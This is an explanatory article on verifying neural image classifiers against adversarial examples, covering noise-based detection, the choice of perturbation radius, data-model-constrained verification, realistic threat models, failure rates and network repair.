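The overall size of the change couldn't reliably separate single clean images from adversarial ones, because some clean images changed more than some adversarial ones. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier on the full list of neuron changes, using adversarial examples from three attacks. The table gives its results as AUROC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The "best rival" is the better of two existing detectors.

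| Attack | CIFAR-10, new method | CIFAR-10, best rival | ImageNet, new method | ImageNet, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.918 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| JSMA | 0.910 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.996 |

The method works well on the first two attacks, though on ImageNet it has no clear advantage over the best competing method. It is weaker on JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a lot. Pu and colleagues attribute this to their noise, which changes all pixels slightly.

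These are good detection results for known attacks with default settings. They don't show that the method would still work against an attacker who knows about it, and Pu and colleagues acknowledge that such attackers have defeated earlier detectors. An adversarial example further inside the wrong class might react less to noise, and a tester could use a verifier to look for one by requiring a larger violation. Pu and colleagues didn't test examples found by verifiers.

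The example network shows how the signal can fail. With noise below 0.0008 per coordinate, both neurons stay on around the seed (0.749, 0.498) and around the failing input (0.737, 0.486). The network is the same linear function in both places, so the same noise changes A and B by the same amounts. The rate is therefore identical for the two inputs, even though only the seed satisfies f ≥ 2.7.

Pu and colleagues found that in one network with a backdoor, small noise changed the neurons less for images with the trigger than for clean images, the reverse of the usual pattern for adversarial examples. The triggered images had the higher rate of change only when the noise was strong enough to destroy the picture. A detector that flags every high rate would therefore miss these images at the noise level that suits ordinary adversarial examples.

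## What a counterexample shows about real vulnerability

A successful replay proves that the deployed network gives a particular answer to a particular input. Whether this is a danger depends on facts that the verifier doesn't check. The answer may be right, the input may never occur, it may be impossible for anyone to produce, or the rest of the system may correct the error.

### An "A" in the region around "O"

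One of the vowel queries that Sena and colleagues ran in 2020 looked for a misread "O" within an L2 radius of 2.5. That is slightly more than the 2.449 between their clean "O" and their clean "A". If that "O" was the seed, ESBMC could have returned a correctly recognised "A", which meets the threshold condition for a misread "O", and a replay would have confirmed it. (The name of the case, "iou30", suggests that the image it actually returned got the answer "U".)

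In 2019, Sena and colleagues used radii of up to 3.5 for an "O", enough to flip 12 of the 25 pixels between black and white.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the right answer for an input that nobody has labelled. The usual shortcut is to keep the seed's label, which is reasonable only if the radius is small enough. One upper limit is the radius at which the regions around two seeds with different labels start to overlap, because any image in the overlap would need both labels. For "A" and "O" this radius is about 1.22, half the distance between them, where both regions contain an image with the six differing pixels at mid-grey.

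Sena and colleagues ran queries at a radius of 1.5 for both letters. If the clean letters were the seeds, no network could keep each letter's label throughout its region. Under their threshold condition, though, a network can avoid a counterexample by keeping all five outputs low on an ambiguous image.

ESBMC found two counterexamples at a radius of 0.3, one for an "A" and one for a "U". These are much better evidence of real errors because no pixel can change by more than 0.3. A person can also check in seconds whether a counterexample is a real error by looking at the image. Sena and colleagues mention "graphical inspection" of their counterexamples but don't report whether anyone checked that the letters were still readable.

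Even a well-chosen radius only approximates sameness of meaning, because a norm measures how much the pixels change, not how the change affects what the picture shows. Flipping six pixels, an L2 distance of 2.45, turns an "O" into an "A". Moving a five-pixel-tall vertical stroke by one column flips ten pixels, an L2 distance of 3.16, but a reader would usually see the same letter. A region of radius 2.5 therefore includes the change to a different letter but excludes the harmless shift.

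### Inputs that could occur

An image can keep its meaning and still be one that no camera or scanner would produce. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, argue that a network's behaviour is undefined for inputs outside the kind of data it learned from, so violations found on those inputs are false reports that waste engineers' time. They cite earlier studies in which test generators produced mostly inputs of this kind, and list DeepConcolic among such generators.

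Their remedy is to make the verifier search only among inputs that a learned model of the data can produce:

1. Train a generative model on the network's training data. One choice is a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses each image to a short list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into an image.
2. Attach the decoder to the front of the network under test. The combined network takes the short list as its input.
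3. Ask the verifier or attack about lists within a chosen range, such as three standard deviations from the average.
4. If it finds a violation, run the list through the decoder to get the image.

The example network shows what this can change. Suppose that real inputs always satisfy x + y = 1.247, as the seed (0.749, 0.498) does. A model with one number z can then produce every real input as (0.749 + z, 0.498 − z), and the combined network is:

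```
g(z) = ReLU(0.004 + 5z) + ReLU(2.741 − 3z)
```

Among inputs that can occur, the lowest value of f is 2.7434, at z = −0.0008, so f ≥ 2.7 holds for all of them at any distance from the seed. An ordinary query with a radius of 0.02 still returns a counterexample such as (0.729, 0.478), but this input would never occur because x + y is 1.207.

Toledo and colleagues first tried the method on a small classifier of clothing images, using 20 properties that apply to all inputs, not just those near a seed. One property requires any image the network classifies as a sneaker to score higher as a sandal than as a shirt. They ran each of four gradient attacks and three verifiers five times on each property. PGD, one of the attacks, found violations in 85 of 100 runs without the data model and in 71 with it.

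The images changed much more than the counts. The best counterexamples from attacks without a data model look like random noise, while most of those found with one resemble boots, trousers or sandals. To measure this, Toledo and colleagues checked how well a second, larger VAE could reproduce each counterexample. The median similarity rose from under 0.1 without the data model to above 0.6 with it.

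They then tested DroNet, a network with over 475,000 neurons that steers a drone from camera images. The ten properties they tested limit how sharply the drone may turn when the network predicts a low risk of collision. The verifiers couldn't handle a network of this size, so this experiment used only PGD. It used two data models, a VAE and a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

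| Data model | Properties violated | Runs with a violation | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 0.11 or less |
| VAE | 6 of 10 | 28 of 50 | 0.42 or more |
| GAN | 2 of 10 | 9 of 50 | 0.42 or more |

The counterexamples again look like noise without a data model, but adding one produces images of roads, trees or a horizon, which I expect an engineer would take more seriously.

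 An engineer could plausibly meet such images in flight.

The similarity score favors images that a VAE can generate easily, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean an image is realistic. On the clothing data, the generated counterexamples tended to score higher than real test images. The lower violation counts are also ambiguous. Some of the lost violations must have involved impossible images, but others may be real violations that the data model can't produce. Toledo and colleagues mention that GANs tend to make sharp images but miss parts of the data, which may be why only two properties were still violated with the GAN.

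A data model can also make a proof possible. No verifier proved any of the clothing properties for all inputs, but a verifier called nnenum succeeded in 25 runs that used the data model. These proofs cover only inputs the model can generate, and the model in this experiment was small, with two input numbers and 24 hidden neurons. On the example network, the proof covers only inputs on the line x + y = 1.247. A faulty sensor that lowers both readings by 0.012 moves the input off that line, and f falls to 2.697.

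### Inputs that someone could produce

A data model is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose an input for being unlikely. The relevant guide is the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A norm and a radius define a threat model in which the attacker can change every input value separately, by a small amount, just before the input reaches the network.

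According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), researchers usually call a network robust if it correctly classifies a guaranteed share of modified test inputs. The paper says it remains unclear how this standard applies to deployed vision systems or to other kinds of data, and that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples.

A tester can write a more realistic threat model into the query's assumption. Suppose an attacker can increase x and y but not reduce them, like someone who can append data to a file but can't delete any. From the seed (0.749, 0.498), f is at least x + 4y, which is at least 2.741, so the property f ≥ 2.7 holds at every radius. An attacker who can also lower the values breaks it at a radius of 0.0115.

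An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so it rounds away any change much smaller than 1/255. Saving an image this way would erase the adjustments of 0.0000002 per pixel that Jia and Rinard used to fool a deployed network, but it could preserve DeepConcolic's closest adversarial examples, which are at a distance of exactly 1/255.

When a network's input comes from a camera, an attacker can usually change an object in the scene but not the pixels directly. Sena and colleagues cite work by Eykholt and others in which graffiti on traffic signs caused misclassifications. Graffiti changes a few pixels by a lot, and the changes have to work from different distances and in different light. A counterexample that changes every pixel slightly doesn't show that such an attack would succeed. Graffiti could also still cause a misclassification after a proof has ruled out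 misclassifications from small changes.

What attackers do in practice is harder to establish. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. This is weak evidence that none happened, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed or unreported. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

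Apruzzese and colleagues also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts then had to review by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that people had known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the 9,000 pages as having "evaded" the detector, which is a stronger claim than the original one that the detector was uncertain about them.

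A more recent paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about security software. It argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and the detectors aren't built to answer their queries. The features also depend on each other, so an attacker can't change them freely. These obstacles are real, though the conclusion also conveniently supports the paper's argument against resource-intensive defences.

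An attacker doesn't need gradients, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one, as a fuzzer does. The attacker would still need some way to see how the system responds. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It finds such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

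The number of queries is also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field, and an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

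### One failure or many

A single counterexample disproves a claim about all inputs in a region, but it gives no failure rate. On the example network, the verifier's answer is the same for two regions with very different shares of failing inputs:

| Radius around (0.749, 0.498) | Does f ≥ 2.7 hold? | Share of the square that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | yes | 0% |
| 0.0115 | no | about 0.03% |
| 0.02 | no | about 8% |

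Probabilistic verification can test whether a property holds for less than a given share of inputs. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, present a method that does this at a confidence level the user chooses. It only needs to run the network, not see its weights, and they report that it scales to large real-world models.

The simplest version of this idea is random sampling. If 459 random inputs from the region all pass, a tester can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the region's inputs fail. At a radius of 0.0115, a sample of this size would contain no failures about 87% of the time. The tester would then be correct to conclude that fewer than 1% fail, although the verifier's answer that the property is false would also be correct.

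Which result matters more depends on where the inputs come from. If small random noise in a sensor causes the changes, a failure rate of 0.03% may be acceptable. But an attacker can reach the failing corner with one gradient step from the seed. Even for sensor noise, the failing share of the square gives the failure rate only if all points in the square are equally likely.

A tester can also measure the share of seeds that have a counterexample nearby. On one of the digit networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, about 2.5% of the test images were correctly classified but had an adversarial example within a radius of 0.1. This share summarizes a network much better than a few selected counterexamples do, but it isn't an error rate, because an image counts in full even if the network misclassifies only a tiny part of the region around it.

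### What the rest of the system does with the error

A network is usually one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, so a counterexample for one of its networks gets an attacker past one layer at most. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so an attacker can't easily tell which change worked.

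Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, tested a system of this kind with DeepConcolic. It follows vehicles in aerial video covering about 35 square kilometres, where each vehicle is smaller than 10 × 10 pixels. For each frame, the system works roughly like this:

1. Compare the frame with a background built from the previous four or five frames, to find things that may have moved.
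2. Use one neural network to decide which of these are vehicles, and a second to locate vehicles that are close together.
3. Predict where the tracked vehicle should be, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with uncertain measurements.
4. Update the track with the nearest detected vehicle, if it is close enough to the prediction.

If no detection is close enough, the filter uses its prediction instead and its uncertainty grows, which widens the area it searches next time. The track can therefore continue even if the detector misses the vehicle once.

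The researchers assumed an attacker could alter the images before they reached the networks. They used DeepConcolic to change up to four consecutive frames so that the detector missed the vehicle, then compared the new track with the original. Some tracks went badly off course. In one example, altering frames 5 and 6 caused a larger deviation than altering frames 11 and 12, and the track eventually returned to the original.

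Changing more frames didn't always do more harm. In another example, altering frames 9 and 10 moved the track further from the original than altering frames 9, 10 and 11. The paper attributes this to uncertainty from the other components. This may be because the filter can switch to another vehicle after a missed detection if the traffic at that moment puts one close enough.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues show only example tracks, so we can't tell from their study how often the system recovers. The study does establish that the number of detector errors is a poor measure of the damage. They instead propose a requirement for the whole system that no small change to the images may move the track by more than a set distance. This is closer to what an operator cares about, but the query would have to cover the filter and a whole sequence of frames as well as the networks.

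### Small failures still break requirements

If a network is required to give the same answer for every input within a radius of 0.01, one counterexample shows that it fails the requirement. A tester can argue that this failure matters however unlikely the input is. The argument is good when someone had a reason to choose that requirement, but much weaker when the radius was chosen for convenience. At the radius of 2.5 used in the vowel experiment, even a perfect classifier could fail.

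The more practical argument is that engineers can use counterexamples to improve the network. The evidence for this is decent when the examples come from attacks. Carlini and colleagues measured gains on test images after adversarial training, so on average the benefit extended beyond the training examples.

There is much less evidence for retraining on a verifier's counterexamples. In 2019 Sena and colleagues planned to add their counterexamples to the training data and to investigate repair, but they did neither in their 2020 experiments. Adversarial training also needs a steady supply of new examples, and ESBMC is far too slow to provide it. At their average of 47 hours per case, finding one counterexample for each of the 200 training images would take more than a year of computing time.

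Repair changes the network directly to remove a known failure. In the example network, the property f ≥ 2.7 fails at the input (0.737, 0.486), where the output is 2.697. Adding 0.003 to every output fixes that input, but (0.729, 0.478) still fails, with an output of 2.668 after the repair. Making the property hold throughout the square of radius 0.02 requires adding at least 0.035.

That repair violates another property, f ≤ 2.8 within a radius of 0.01. The original network satisfies it with a highest output of 2.791, but the repair raises that to 2.826. Adding a single constant can't satisfy both requirements, because the upper limit leaves room for only 0.009. A more flexible repair might satisfy both, but any change to the weights invalidates the earlier proofs, so the tester has to verify every property again after retraining or repair.

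### When the verifier finds nothing

Unlike a timeout or a failed attack, a proof shows that no input in the region violates the property, provided that the verifier is sound and the proof accounts for rounding. An attacker therefore can't find one, no matter how much they know about the network or how many queries they send.

The proof doesn't cover other seeds, larger changes, or a shift of the whole image that exceeds the radius. It also doesn't show that the system around the network is safe, since an attacker may be able to bypass the network.

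It also doesn't show that the network's output is correct, because local robustness only requires the output to stay the same. A network that outputs "O" for every image is robust at any radius, and only a test on labelled images would reveal that it gets every other letter wrong.
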